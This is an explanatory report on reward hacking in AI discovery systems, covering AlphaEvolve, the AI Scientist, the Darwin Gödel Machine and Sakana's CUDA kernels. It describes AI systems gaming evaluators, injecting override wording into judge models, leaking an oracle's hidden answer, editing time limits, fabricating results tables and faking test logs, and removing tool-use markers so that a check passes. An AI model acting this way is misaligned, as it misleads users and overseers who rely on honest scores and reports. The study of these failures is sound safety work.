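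An evaluator can safely tolerate small errors when a theorem guarantees that an exact solution exists nearby. The kissing number is the largest number of equal spheres that can touch a central one without overlapping. AlphaEvolve raised the best known value in 11 dimensions from 592 to 593. Its evaluator added up the overlaps between spheres, and rounding often kept the total from reaching exactly zero. Once the total fell below about $10^{-20}$, the team could use simple mathematical results to prove that a nearby arrangement had no overlap. The first polygon verifier had no such guarantee. On a problem about spreading points evenly over a sphere, the team accepted errors up to $10^{-8}$ and left the proof for later, so those results are still only candidates.

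Tao writes that AlphaEvolve did well when it chose how finely to sample a function, provided that the score conservatively allowed for the possible error. Without that allowance, a program could choose whichever grid gave it the best score.

AlphaEvolve does not always exploit an evaluator's tolerance. One test problem was to stack blocks so that they lean as far as possible over the edge of a table. The evaluator published by Georgiev and colleagues allows a small tolerance in its check of each block. For stacks of four or more blocks, a program could use that tolerance to claim slightly more overhang than is possible. The model's notes mention the tolerance by name, which shows that it had processed the details of the check, but its program stayed inside the limit by twice the tolerance. Cheating would have gained very little, so this is weak evidence of what the model would do for a larger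 gain.

For some problems, the team added a second check. They computed the areas of overlapping triangles with a geometry library and confirmed them by dense sampling. They also retested finished polynomials on a finer grid than the search had used. A second check catches false high scores, but if it runs only at the end, the search may already have spent most of its time refining an exploit.

Few of these exploits were likely to end up as false theorems. Google Research's *AI as a research partner* requires any AI-made discovery in mathematics to have either a proof that a computer can check or an expert who certifies it. Exploits are more likely to mislead when a search fails. Tao suggests routinely running tools like AlphaEvolve on new conjectures to check for obvious counterexamples, and he described testing inequalities this way in a statement Google DeepMind published in May 2026.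 If an exploit has taken over the population, the search has largely stopped looking for real counterexamples, so its failure to find one is poor evidence for the conjecture.

### Eleven mathematicians and a critique agent

Bäuerle and colleagues studied how mathematicians outside Google DeepMind used AlphaEvolve, drawing on interviews, messages and records of the runs. Over three months, 11 faculty members and senior researchers ran more than 2,300 experiments on problems they chose in combinatorics, geometry and probability. One participant said that often, when they "thought it was doing well, it was cheating".

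The candidate that redefined the length of a list came from this study. It could do so because Python's `len(x)` runs code that belongs to the object `x`. To prevent this, the evaluator would have needed to copy the entries into its own list and count those. Better arithmetic would not have helped, because the length it started from was false. An optimiser that only moves points around could not have found this trick, since it involves writing a new class. Bäuerle and colleagues say that AlphaEvolve's exploits can be particularly ingenious because a language model writes the changes.

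Two safeguards were meant to catch such exploits before a search began. When a user tested a new experiment, a "critique agent" checked the setup for known weaknesses. This agent was a language model prompted with patterns that the AlphaEvolve team had seen lead to reward hacking. The user could also run the starting program and the evaluator in a sandbox, look at the scores and pictures, and fix any problems before launching a search that might take days.

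Bäuerle and colleagues report that the agent was good at spotting common problems, but that reward hacks still often emerged during the runs. This is expected given the agent's design. Its prompt was built from past exploits, which made it least useful against new ones, and it reviewed the setup before the search had written any candidates. The mathematicians dealt with the remaining hacks by hand, using their usual short trial runs and restarts.

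Bäuerle and colleagues call reward hacking "frequent" and "common", but don't report how many of the 2,300 experiments had it or how many setups the agent flagged. They also didn't compare users who had the agent with users who didn't, and they acknowledge that the evidence for their tools' effectiveness is limited. A count of gamed experiments would need careful interpretation, because many experiments were revised versions of earlier ones, and exploits were one reason for revising them. A rate per problem would be more informative, and the team could probably calculate one because it logged every setup and the candidates it led to.

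### Why FunSearch has no similar record

There appear to be no published cases of FunSearch gaming its evaluator. Romera-Paredes and colleagues describe none in the original paper, and none seems to have been reported in the later reimplementation by the mathematician Jordan Ellenberg and co-authors. This is not strong evidence that it never happened, since a FunSearch run can involve millions of samples and nobody reads most of them. But those millions also give FunSearch far more chances to find a loophole than AlphaEvolve gets from its thousands, so if FunSearch's evaluators had been as easy to exploit as AlphaEvolve's, someone would probably have noticed.

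The cap set problem offered little to exploit. Its rule involves only whole numbers, so the evaluator can check it without rounding and needs no numerical tolerance. The fixed code also builds the set and counts its elements, so the count doesn't rely on a list supplied by the candidate.

AlphaEvolve's record is some evidence that exact checks help. The exploits that Georgiev and colleagues describe involved numerical integration, straight lines drawn between points, near-equal distances and unreliable language models. They describe none on problems where the evaluator only checked whole numbers. One such problem was to choose as many points as possible from a 64 × 64 grid without any three forming an isosceles triangle. AlphaEvolve found a set of 112, which other researchers had suspected was possible but had failed to find in months of trying. But nobody selected the problems to test whether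 exact checks help, and the list with the false length shows that even counting is unsafe when the candidate supplies the object being counted.

The length of the code probably matters too. A function of 10 to 20 lines has little room for a new class or a change to the surrounding program. This fits the finding in *Let the Barbarians In* that whole-file rewrites bring more reward hacking. But FunSearch also used a weaker model that saw almost none of the code around its function, so it would have had trouble exploiting the evaluator on purpose, even if the evaluator had a flaw. The published results cannot separate these explanations. Running a current model inside FunSearch's cap set program, with the evaluator visible in the prompt, would be a simple first test.

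## What happens when the scorer is itself a language model?

People use a language model as a scorer when they cannot write the check in code, for example to judge whether a paper is interesting or a reply is harmful. Scoring code that counts points on a grid is unaffected by comments in the candidate program, but a model judge receives its instructions and the candidate as a single text, and any part of that text can affect its verdict. If the candidate contains a claim that it is correct, the judge may treat the claim as evidence. The candidate can also contain instructions, which the judge cannot reliably distinguish from the user's.

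*Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) studies models trained by reinforcement learning against model judges. It tests the judges with strings that contain no answer, such as the French for "it is correct". Whether training finds a loophole depends on how often the model already writes such a string and how often the judge accepts it. If the model wrote one about 4% of the time and the judge accepted it about 10% of the time, the model would earn roughly one undeserved reward per training step, or 300 over the whole run. That is about the scale at which a model had exploited another judge. Far fewer undeserved rewards may be enough to mislead a discovery system, because one overrated program can become the parent of many others.

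Judges also tend to give higher scores to writing like their own. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey, attributes this to the fact that judges give higher scores to text they can easily predict, and a generator from the same model family produces such text. Using several judges reduces the bias only to the extent that they actually differ.

Better instructions may not help much. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes six rounds of calibrating a judge. Four rounds changed the content of the judge's marking guide and brought no progress. The only gain came from fixing the order in which the judge wrote its output.

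### An oracle that gave away the answer

Georgiev and colleagues end their paper with two experiments in which the programs that AlphaEvolve wrote could themselves call language models. In the first, a guessing game, each program had to identify hidden mathematical functions and earned 1,000 units of play money for each correct guess. It could pay 1 unit to learn the function's value at a point, 10 units to send a simple question to an "oracle", a language model that had been given the function, or 10 units to consult a second model that had not. The game ended after five wrong guesses.

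At first the programs worked as intended. They queried the oracle about whether the function was periodic or a polynomial, passed the answers and some of the function's values to the second model, and ran the search code that model wrote.

Scoring a single program on about a hundred functions took hundreds of calls, so the team could afford only very cheap models. The oracle had instructions never to reveal the function, but certain phrasings made it restate the problem, including the function, before answering. One reply began with the statement that it was straightforward to decide whether 1/(x+6) was periodic. From then on, the highest-scoring programs were the ones that got the oracle to reveal the function fastest.

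Ordinary code confirmed that the guesses were correct. But extracting the hidden function counts as evaluator tampering, because that function was the evaluator's answer key.

The team fixed the leak by accepting only "yes" or "no" from the oracle and turning any other reply into "yes". Each answer then carried at most one bit of information, so picking one function out of a million would take at least 20 questions. The restriction also made the answers less useful, because the cheap oracle was often wrong, especially about complicated functions, and a bare "yes" came with no explanation that the program could check for mistakes. The evolved programs still beat programs that could not call a model, but they were less reliable than the team had hoped, partly because the second model often wrote poor search code. Georgiev and colleagues think better models would make the game work.

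### Three guards and two questions

The second experiment used a logic puzzle. Three guards stand in front of three doors, which hide $0, $100 and $110. One guard always tells the truth, one always lies, and the third tells the truth only when the question is about the prize behind Door A. The player can ask two yes/no questions before opening a door.

AlphaEvolve had to write a program that asked guards questions in English and chose a door. Three cheap language models played the guards, each with a description of the situation and its own rule. The program's score was its average winnings over all 36 arrangements of guards and prizes. Opening a door at random earns $70 on average.

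AlphaEvolve found a perfect strategy within minutes of finding its first good ones. The strategy is to ask a guard, in effect, "If I asked you whether the $110 is behind Door A, would you say yes?" If the prize is there, the truthful guard says yes. The liar would have said no to the plain question, so it lies about that and also says yes. Two questions of this kind are enough to find the $110 every time.

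The perfect strategy earned only $83, because the cheap models could not reliably follow the nested question. AlphaEvolve then tried other wordings. The right-hand column below shows whether each question would still get a true answer from all three guards if they followed their rules.

| Type of question | Average winnings | Works on guards that follow the rules? |
|---|---|---|
| Nested question, first wording | $83 | Yes |
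| Nested question with the inner question set apart | $93 | Yes |
| Nested question that first states its topic | $94 | Yes |
| Plain question presented as a fact-check | $96 | No |
| Plain question, asking the guard to answer as the truthful one | $98 | No |
| Plain question after a claim that the system had a fault | $103 | No |
| Plain question after a longer announcement that the guard's rules no longer applied | $110 | No |

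Some of these steps are small enough to be luck. If one of the 36 trials ends at the empty door instead of the $110 door, the average falls by about $3. The last wording may not always work, even though it got a perfect score. A wording that succeeds in 97% of trials would get all 36 right about a third of the time, and a search that tries many versions keeps the lucky ones. The overall rise from $83 to $110 is much too large to be luck.

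### Cheating, or repairing a faulty simulation?

AlphaEvolve was arguably repairing the simulation. Its logic had been right from the start and would have earned $110 from competent guards. The evaluator was at fault, and the user had asked for the highest expected profit.

This defence works for the wordings that earned $93 and $94, because they ask the same logical question more clearly and would still earn $110 from guards that followed the rules. It does not work for the later ones. The final program simply asked whether the $110 was behind Door B. Under the rules, the liar would answer falsely, and so would the third guard, because the question is not about Door A. The program got its perfect score by making the models stop playing the guards, which removed the puzzle. This was gaming, because a user who wanted the puzzle solved would not accept $110 as a measure of that. It was also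 tampering, because it worked by overriding the evaluator's instructions.

The experiment also gives unusually good evidence about how the exploit arose. AlphaEvolve first correctly identified the guards' interpretation of the logic as the bottleneck in its written reasoning. It then proposed a "prompt injection", meaning instructions placed in text that a model is supposed to treat as input, and wrote that "we attack the framework of the simulation itself". Georgiev and colleagues place this passage before the questions that used the method, so it is hard to read as an explanation invented afterwards. The language model wrote the exploit in response to its analysis of the evaluator, and the scores then helped it find the most effective wording.

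The oracle could have first leaked the function by accident. Georgiev and colleagues write that AlphaEvolve "figured out" how to ask, but they publish no reasoning from that run. A cheap model that sometimes restates the function could do so in reply to a question that didn't request it, and selection would then favour the program that had asked the question.

### Two older cases

Model judges had failed in similar ways in earlier systems. *Generating a Diversity of Challenging Programming Puzzles with Autotelic Generative Models* (Pourcel, Colas and colleagues, 2023) describes ACES, which writes Python puzzles and tries to cover as many combinations of programming skills as possible. One language model writes a puzzle for a chosen combination, and another labels the skills that the puzzle requires. The system files the puzzle under that label and uses it as an example for later puzzles.

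In early experiments, the first model wrote simple, generic puzzles with descriptions that falsely listed the requested skills, and the labelling model based its labels on those descriptions. Because the false labels were often rare combinations, ACES picked these puzzles as examples more often, which spread the misleading descriptions further. *AI Finds A Way* adds that this happened in a test that started from only three puzzles, and that most categories filled up with irrelevant code.

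The generator may not have planned to mislead, though *AI Finds A Way* describes it as lying. Its prompt named the skills, and language models commonly repeat a request when they describe the result. Selection then rewarded the habit. The fix was to have a model write the description separately, without seeing which skills the generator had been asked for.

ACES measured a puzzle's difficulty by having a solver model attempt it 50 times, rather than by asking a model to rate it. The fewer times the solver succeeded, the higher the puzzle scored, provided that it succeeded at least once. Pourcel and colleagues point out that this score has a loophole too. A puzzle that randomly accepts one answer in fifty, right or wrong, would look extremely hard but solvable. It would have a 64% chance of at least one success in 50 attempts, though they never saw such a puzzle.

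The other case comes from safety testing, where *Rainbow Teaming* (Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues, 2024) used evolutionary search to find prompts that make a language model give unsafe replies. The first version ranked prompts by the probability a safety classifier assigned to the reply being unsafe. According to Samvelyan in *AI Finds A Way*, the search found strange prompts that confused the classifier as well as the target, so the classifier marked safe replies as unsafe and the archive filled up with attacks that did not work.

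A later comparison shows the same pattern. The version that optimised the score from the Llama Guard classifier had a higher success rate than the alternative when Llama Guard judged success, but a lower one when GPT-4 did. Llama Guard's score also could not exceed 1, so once prompts scored close to 1, the search had little basis for choosing between them.

The team replaced the original scorer with a judge that read two replies and chose the less safe one. It judged each pair in both orders, since models can favour whichever reply comes first. This worked better, but the new judge was also a different model, Llama 2 70B, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from judging in pairs.

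On 100 prompts and replies, Llama Guard agreed with human annotators 78% of the time, while the annotators agreed with one another 83% of the time. It had therefore seemed a good stand-in for people, but agreement on a sample like this is weak evidence of how well it will judge the unusual cases that a search finds once it optimises the judge's score.

### Did the AI Scientist exploit its reviewer?

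The AI Scientist's automated reviewer has been similarly tested against human decisions. In the version that Lu and colleagues describe, OpenAI's o4-mini reads the finished paper and writes five independent reviews, with scores for soundness, presentation and contribution. A model acting as a conference's area chair then combines them into one decision. The first version used GPT-4o. The choice of model mattered a great deal. Before the team adjusted the acceptance threshold, Claude 3.5 Sonnet accepted 95% of the papers that a conference had rejected.

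There is no published evidence that the AI Scientist learned to exploit this reviewer, and it had little opportunity to. The original design fed reviews back into the archive of ideas, but *The AI Scientist* says that the reported runs generated ideas without waiting for reviews. The team saw no drop in the average review score after this change, although they would have expected one if the feedback had been teaching the system to please its reviewer. The scores were also low. Averages ranged from 2.0 to about 4.1 across models and topics, while accepted papers at the conference whose review form the reviewer used average around 6.

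The automated reviewer missed a misleading claim in one generated paper, which reported a "3.3% improvement" when an error measure had worsened, rising from 0.090 to 0.093. The review listed several other weaknesses, scored the paper 5 out of 10 and rejected it. Whether the false claim raised the score is unknown, but correcting the sentence and rerunning the review many times would test this cheaply, since each review cost at most 50 cents.

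In the newer, template-free version of the AI Scientist, the models that steer the experiments influence the search more than the reviewer does. If GPT-4o finds a problem in an experiment's plots, such as a missing legend, the system marks the experiment as "buggy". Plot quality also affects which of the remaining experiments the system extends. This could favour experiments that look tidy over ones that are sound, though nobody appears to have tested this.

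Lu and colleagues also used the automated reviewer to measure progress. Its scores rose with newer models and more computing time, which UBC Computer Science's *Researchers create an “AI Scientist” that conducts its own scientific research* presents as an improvement in the quality of the papers. Some of the rise probably does reflect better papers, but newer models also write more convincingly, and a reviewer that sees only the paper cannot easily distinguish quality from persuasive writing. The human check covered three manuscripts, too few to confirm a trend.

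### Polishing a paper for a model reviewer

More recent experiments show that better presentation alone can raise a model reviewer's score. *No Hidden Prompts Needed!* (2026) set up a loop much like a discovery system's. A program edited a paper's presentation, left its scientific content unchanged, and used the AI reviewer's feedback to choose the next edits. The attack succeeded 75.1% of the time, with an average gain of 1.21 points across three widely used models. *Review Arcade* (2026) found a smaller effect. Automated rewriting raised the overall score of 36% of papers, but the study could not determine whether it would also have swayed human reviewers.

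People sometimes disagree with model reviewers about which papers are better. *LLM-REVal* (2025) took 15 pairs of papers on matching topics, one by a person and one by a language model, for which model reviewers had scored the machine-written paper much higher. Human judges preferred the human-written paper in 56.7% of cases and the machine-written one in 33.3%. The sample is small, and choosing the pairs with the largest gaps in score would tend to pick out the reviewers' worst errors.

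Model reviewers also differ widely from one another. At Agents4Science, a conference for papers written by AI, three models reviewed every submission with the same instructions. *Exploring the use of AI authors and reviewers at Agents4Science* (2025) gives their average scores as 2.30 for GPT-5, 3.0 for Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.23 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Papers needed an average of 4.0 to advance, so a typical submission would have passed if Gemini had been the only reviewer. The organisers caught two papers that tried to manipulate the reviewers, and accepted neither.

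*ScientistTwo* (2026) describes a discovery system that runs extra experiments and rewrites its papers in response to criticism from an AI reviewer, ScholarPeer. The team then scored the revised papers with a second AI reviewer that had not guided the revisions. The second reviewer's acceptance rate also rose, most clearly after the first round. This is some evidence of real improvement, and the extra experiments make it more plausible, but two language models may both give higher scores for the same superficial features. The team also checked separately whether the claimed results could be reproduced, which is better protection against this problem.

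*Jr. AI Scientist and Its Risk Report* (2025) notes that a system could invent all of its supporting experiments and a reviewer that reads only the manuscript would be unable to tell. In tests that *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (2026) cites, AI reviewers accepted up to 82% of fabricated papers under the conditions most favourable to the attacker. The same paper cites an audit of flawed and sound AI-generated research, in which auditors were 53.7% accurate when they had only the manuscript and 81.5% accurate when they also had records of the work behind it.

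## What did the AI Scientist do to its time limits?

The AI Scientist's best-known misbehaviour involved its experiments rather than its reviewer. *The AI Scientist* describes three kinds of incident. In one run, the system added a command that made its experiment script relaunch itself, and Python processes multiplied until someone intervened. In another, it saved a checkpoint, a full copy of the model in training, after every update and used nearly a terabyte of storage. In some cases, when an experiment exceeded the time limit, the system tried to extend the limit in the code instead of making the experiment faster. *AI Finds A Way* shows one such edit, which changed the limit from two hours to four.

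Much of the press coverage concluded that the AI had rewritten its own controls. Some commentators interpreted the incidents together as a system acquiring more computing time, more storage and more copies of itself, which some theories of AI risk predict for an AI with almost any goal. The developers' wording encouraged this reading. *AI Finds A Way* describes the system trying "sneaky ways to run code for longer", including modifying "its own execution script".

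### Which file held the limit?

*Evaluating Sakana's AI Scientist* (2025) explains that the user must supply a plotting script and the first version of the experiment file, `experiment.py`. The coding assistant, Aider, then edits these files. The harness runs `experiment.py` after each change and sends any error or timeout back to Aider to fix.

The harness in Sakana AI's released code enforces the time limit from `perform_experiments.py`, a file Aider does not get to edit. The company's screenshot shows a change to `experiment.py`. Readers who compared the two objected that the AI Scientist had edited only the file it was supposed to edit, not its own controls. They also found nothing in the released prompts that mentioned the time limit or told the model not to change it.

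The paper supports part of this objection. It describes the experiment code as open to arbitrary edits and treats a timeout as another failure for Aider to fix. If a model is asked to fix a timeout and can change only the experiment, its obvious options are to speed up the experiment or look for a limit to raise.

However, the released code may not be the code that ran. The edited line in the screenshot uses a variable called `og_t0`, which the released templates use to time a run, but none of those templates contains a time limit. The released logs don't contain a matching run either. There are at least three possibilities:

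- An earlier template contained the limit, and nothing else enforced it. The edit would then have removed a real control.
- The harness enforced its own limit as well. The edit would then have had no effect, because the harness would still have stopped the run after two hours.
- The model had added the limit to the script itself in an earlier edit, and was changing its own code.

The model's note in the screenshot mentions a timeout after 7,200 seconds. This matches the limit that Lu and colleagues give for each experiment, but a two-hour limit inside the script could have produced the same message. The original template and harness would probably show which limit caused the timeout.

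### Gaming, bugs and an unclear case

The relaunch was almost certainly a bug. The prompt included the statement "we will run the command" after each change, followed by the command and a requirement that the proposed change use the same format. A model could easily take this to mean that the change should include the command. The model's note fits this explanation, since it described the aim as starting the next experiment automatically when the current one finished. The `os.system` call it used normally waits for the new program to end, so each copy would have stayed open while the next one ran. That would explain the growing number of processes. A relaunched copy might keep running past the original's time limit, as the developers' account implies, but there is no sign that this script produced a usable result. *AI Finds A Way* reports that it called itself endlessly and crashed.

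The checkpoints were also a bug, since the system gained nothing by using so much storage. A checkpoint of a model with ten million parameters, including the optimiser's state, takes about 120 megabytes, so around 8,000 of them would fill a terabyte.

It is unclear whether the AI Scientist's edits to its time limit count as gaming. The developers plainly did not want the system to extend the limit, whether or not they had written a rule against it, but gaming also requires a higher score. If an edit worked, an experiment that should have failed could have finished and gone into a paper, which would be evaluator tampering. If the harness stopped the run anyway, the edit was at most a failed attempt. The published accounts describe attempts and do not report that any experiment got the extra time.

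The same freedom to repair the script was sometimes useful. The developers had forgotten to create a results folder in one of their templates, and the AI Scientist fixed the error in every run that produced a paper. A model told only to get a failing script to run may treat a missing folder and a short time limit as the same sort of problem.

A less famous failure in the same paper fits the definition of gaming better. In the language-modelling experiments, the system trained small models to predict the next character of a text and scored them on perplexity, which is lower when predictions are better. A few of the system's ideas leaked information about later characters to the model, which lowered perplexity without improving the model's ability to predict. The leaks may well have been accidental, but the false scores made the experiments look successful.

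An early prompt told the system always to include ablations, which are experiments that remove one part of a method to see how much it matters. When the system had not run any, it sometimes made up a whole table of results, so the developers told it to report only results it had directly observed.

### How much sandboxing was there?

A sandbox is an isolated environment that restricts what a program can use or change. The developers wrote in 2024 that their code had "minimal direct sandboxing", whereas *AI Finds A Way* describes the experiments as running in "a controlled sandbox". The 2024 description fits the incidents better, since ordinary limits on storage and the number of processes would have stopped two of the incidents early. Without isolation, a running script could in principle also have changed the harness's files, although nobody reports that this happened. The 2024 paper recommended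 running the system in a container, restricting its internet access and limiting its storage.

The 2026 *Nature* paper by Lu and colleagues gives the time limits, but its main text and methods section do not mention sandboxing or the earlier incidents. This omission is notable because the template-free version writes its experiments from scratch and the harness runs them immediately. The paper does list dangerous experiments among the risks of automated research and calls for more work on keeping open-ended AI safe. Its ethics approval concerned the human reviewers who read the generated papers.

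Other developers have described their precautions in more detail. *AutoResearchClaw* (2026) runs each experiment in a temporary container with 8 gigabytes of memory, a time limit and no network connection. Before running the code, it also checks for forbidden commands, including `os.system`, so it would have rejected the script that relaunched itself. The system in *Closing the empirical loop* (2025) lets its coding agent choose how long a program may run, up to a fixed maximum. This seems sensible, because an agent with a slow experiment can ask for more time without bypassing a control.

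### The Darwin Gödel Machine

A clearer case of tampering came from the Darwin Gödel Machine, a coding agent that rewrites its own code. Sakana AI developed it with Jeff Clune's laboratory at the University of British Columbia. The system keeps an archive of agents, has them modify themselves, and scores the new versions on programming benchmarks. According to Sakana AI's *The Darwin Gödel Machine*, this process raised the system's score on SWE-bench, a set of real software problems from GitHub, from 20% to 50%.

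The agents sometimes pretended to use tools. In one case, an agent wrote a fake log showing that its unit tests had run and passed. The log became part of the agent's context, and the agent later treated its changes as tested. Sakana AI presents this as reward hacking, but it is a doubtful example. The fake log mainly misled the agent itself and could not raise the score directly, because the benchmark runs its own tests.

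The developers then asked the system to fix the problem and scored its attempts. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (2025) explains that the software inserted special markers whenever an agent really used a tool. If the markers appeared in the model's ordinary text, the model was imitating a tool call. Some agents removed the markers, against their instructions. The check then found no imitation and reported success, and one of these agents got a perfect score without solving the problem. Another agent made some real progress and scored 1.67 without such tricks.

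This was tampering, a form of gaming, because the agents removed the evidence that the evaluator relied on. The rule was explicit and the score rose, both of which are uncertain in the AI Scientist's case. The developers caught the tampering because the archive recorded every change. The motive is less certain, because some agents tried to solve the problem by deleting invented tool calls from the output, and deleting the markers as well would be a small further change.

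The developers hid the code of the checking functions from the agents during self-modification. *Darwin Gödel Machine* reports that the agents hacked more often when they could see this code. This is some evidence that models write exploits in response to what they read about the evaluator.

### Flattering benchmarks, metrics and results

Incidents like these don't show how often an AI scientist produces misleading results in routine work. In *The more you automate, the less you see*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah tested for such results in Agent Laboratory, an open-source research assistant, and The AI Scientist v2, the template-free version. They invented a task so that the systems could not have seen it in training. Each item is a sequence of coloured shapes, and a hidden rule, such as requiring exactly three triangles, determines whether the correct answer is "accept" or "reject".

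In the first test, the system had to choose four of 20 datasets, which had random names and spanned five levels of difficulty. Each had a best known accuracy, which was higher for the easier datasets. When The AI Scientist v2 could see these figures, 47.1% of its choices came from the easiest level, compared with 18.0% when it could not. This looks like cherry-picking, although the easy datasets were not obviously the most flattering choice, because a higher best known accuracy is harder to beat. Agent Laboratory mostly ignored difficulty and took the first four datasets on the list in 82.4% of the runs in which it made a choice.

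The second test checked whether the systems trained on the test data. Luo and colleagues secretly gave 20% or 30% of the test items the wrong label, so a method that hadn't trained on them should score no more than about 80% or 70%. Agent Laboratory exceeded this limit in one of 20 runs, by one percentage point. The AI Scientist v2 exceeded it in five of 20, and four of those scores were between 97% and 100%.

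Neither system had trained on the test data. In the suspicious runs, they had used only part of the data provided or made up a new dataset, and the finished papers did not always disclose this. According to its logs, Agent Laboratory made up one dataset to speed up training or prototyping. A system that shortens its experiment like this keeps to its time limit but does more damage than one that asks for two more hours, because its result no longer answers the user's question. A perfect score on data that the system made for itself is gaming, even if it made the data only to save time.

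The third test provided two equally valid measures of accuracy and arranged the errors in the test data so that one measure looked worse than the other. Agent Laboratory's choice depended mainly on which measure the prompt listed first. When the shape-based measure came first, Agent Laboratory reported only that measure in all 20 runs, including the ten in which it made the results look worse. The AI Scientist v2 reported neither measure in 16 of 40 runs and used substitutes such as its training loss. Luo and colleagues found no evidence that either system chose metrics to make its results look better.

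The last test produced the strongest evidence of bias. Both systems use a language model to choose which experiment to develop or report, and that model has access to the test results. Luo and colleagues took sets of five experiments that ranked in the same order on training, validation and test data. They reversed only the test scores, so that the experiment with the best training and validation results had the worst test result. A selector that did not use test scores would have made the same choices as before. Each figure below comes from 200 trials.

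| System and test scores | Chose the experiment with the best training and validation results | Chose the one with the worst |
|---|---|---|
| Agent Laboratory, original | 78.5% | 1.0% |
| Agent Laboratory, reversed | 43.5% | 10.0% |
| The AI Scientist v2, original | 82.0% | 0.0% |
| The AI Scientist v2, reversed | 31.5% | 49.0% |

Choosing by test score is a well-known mistake in machine learning, because the winner's score then includes some luck. The harness is mostly at fault, because it gives the selector test scores that should be withheld. The experiment shows that selectors use these scores but does not measure how much this inflates the results in real papers. With only five candidates, the effect of luck may be small. If five methods have a true accuracy of 80% and their errors are independent, the best score will overstate accuracy by about half a percentage point on a test of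 10,000 items, and by about two points on a test of 500. The inflation would be larger with more candidates, or if one had a flaw that raised its test score.

These problems are hard to see in the finished paper. For each of the four problems, Luo and colleagues had a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, check 200 projects, half of which had the problem. Given only the paper, the model was right 51.4% of the time, about as good as guessing. Given the logs and code too, it was right 74.0% of the time, but it still wrongly flagged 30% of the sound projects. The researchers planted some of the flaws by hand because data leakage and metric misuse were rare or absent in the systems' own work. The model's accuracy on naturally occurring flaws could therefore be different.

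## How have systems that optimise code reported gains that were not real?

When a discovery system speeds up existing code, the evaluator has to check that the new program is faster and that it still does its work. Speed is easy to measure, unlike the quality of a research paper, so the task looks safe. But a program can also run faster by skipping the work, and in most of the cases below, the evaluator's check for this was the weaker of the two.

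### The AI CUDA Engineer

In February 2025, Sakana AI announced a system that writes kernels, the small programs that carry out operations such as matrix multiplication on a graphics chip (GPU). Most machine-learning researchers never write code in CUDA, NVIDIA's platform for programming its GPUs, because the Python library PyTorch comes with ready-made kernels.

*The AI CUDA Engineer* (Lange, Prasad and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which language models rewrite a PyTorch operation as a plain function and then translate it into a CUDA kernel. A test harness runs both the kernel and the PyTorch original. The kernel counts as correct if their outputs agree within a small tolerance, and its score is the original's running time divided by its own. An evolutionary search then gives the models up to five correct kernels, ordered from slowest to fastest, and prompts them to write a better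 one.

The team used KernelBench, a benchmark of 250 PyTorch tasks ranging from single operations to whole neural networks. The system's kernels matched or beat PyTorch on 186 tasks, with a median speedup of 1.52 times on those tasks and 1.34 times over all 250. The announcement led with a few much larger speedups of at least 50 times. According to *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (2025), by Gareth Halfacree, the company claimed speedups of 10 to 100 times for "common PyTorch operations".

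A very large speedup is possible. One reported speedup, of about 57 times, was for multiplying by a diagonal matrix, which has zeros everywhere except on its diagonal. For an *n* × *n* matrix this takes only *n*² multiplications, but a program that treats the diagonal matrix as an ordinary one does *n*³. If the PyTorch version did that, the speedup could be real, though mostly because the PyTorch version was inefficient.

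Sakana AI also released more than 17,000 kernels, which let outsiders test its claims within days. A TechCrunch report that Kowatek reposted, *Sakana walks back claims that its AI can dramatically speed up model training*, describes users on X who found that the system made training slower, including one who measured a threefold slowdown. Lucas Beyer, then at OpenAI, wrote that the code was wrong in a subtle way. He added that getting wildly different results from two benchmark runs should have warned the company.

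Import AI (2025), a newsletter, reports that a user who examined some of the kernels found the cause. The system had found a memory exploit in the evaluation code that let some kernels avoid the correctness check.

The exploit relied on reused memory. When PyTorch finishes with a block of GPU memory, it normally keeps the block for reuse without wiping it. If the harness runs the PyTorch original first, the correct answer can remain in such a block. PyTorch may then allocate the same block for the kernel's output. A kernel that writes nothing will then return the correct answer in almost no time, and it passes the check because the harness is comparing the answer with a copy of itself.

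According to Halfacree's original article, Sakana AI had already thrown out some early results because the system had reused the output of an earlier PyTorch run. The developers therefore knew about this kind of exploit before the launch, but had not prevented every form of it.

This was tampering, because the kernels' answers came from the evaluator's own reference output, but it did not require a plan. Programmers routinely request uninitialised memory for a kernel's output, since the kernel is supposed to overwrite it. A sound check rejects a kernel that mistakenly leaves part of its output unwritten, but this check could pass one because the unwritten memory could still hold the reference output. Such a kernel also finished sooner, so selection for speed would favour kernels that wrote less and less.

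By 24 February, four days after the report's date, Sakana AI had issued a correction. The company apologised, said it had made the evaluation more robust, and promised to revise the paper. It also said that the system could find other exploits in the benchmark's tasks. Its chief executive, David Ha, told Nikkei Asia that the system had "cheated", according to Techmeme's *Sakana CEO David Ha says its AI CUDA Engineer "cheated"*. Ha said preliminary results showed a true gain closer to 10% to 100%, or speedups of 1.1 to 2 times. The original median of 1.52 falls within that range, so the worst errors were probably in the largest reported speedups. However, the median came from the same faulty harness, so it cannot confirm the new estimate.

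Seven months later, Lange, Sun and colleagues (2025) reported in *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization* that a newer version of the system achieved an average speedup of 3.13 times on 200 of the KernelBench tasks. The average fell to 1.49 times when they excluded the tasks with exploitable flaws. Some kernels had passed all of KernelBench's checks with false speedups of 50 to 120 times.

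These exploits came from the tasks themselves. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, had identified about 40 flawed tasks in the benchmark. Some have outputs so close to zero that a kernel could return zeros and stay within the tolerance. In others, the output barely changes when the random inputs change, so a kernel could return a stored answer. A third group compares the kernel with needlessly slow PyTorch code. If the team excluded about 40 of its 200 tasks, the speedups on those tasks must have averaged nearly 10 times:

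$$\frac{200 \times 3.13 - 160 \times 1.49}{40} \approx 9.7$$

All this is loophole exploitation, since the evaluator ran as written, though a few cases are debatable. If the last step of a task cancels everything before it, the output is the same for every input, and a kernel that skips the earlier steps is mathematically correct. But a user who wanted to know how well the system writes kernels would not accept the speedup as evidence.

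The same team built a stricter benchmark, robust-kbench, which tests each kernel under several settings and uses more realistic tasks. The best speedups on it were about 2.5x.

### A memory limit that nobody enforced

The KV cache search described earlier, in which two programs lost the `[-k:]` that limited how many entries they kept, had a similar gap in its evaluation. In the final test, each candidate was supposed to discard 88% of the cache, but the evaluator never counted the entries and relied on the candidate to apply the limit itself. A model generally answers better with more of the text in memory, so keeping too many entries tended to raise a candidate's score.

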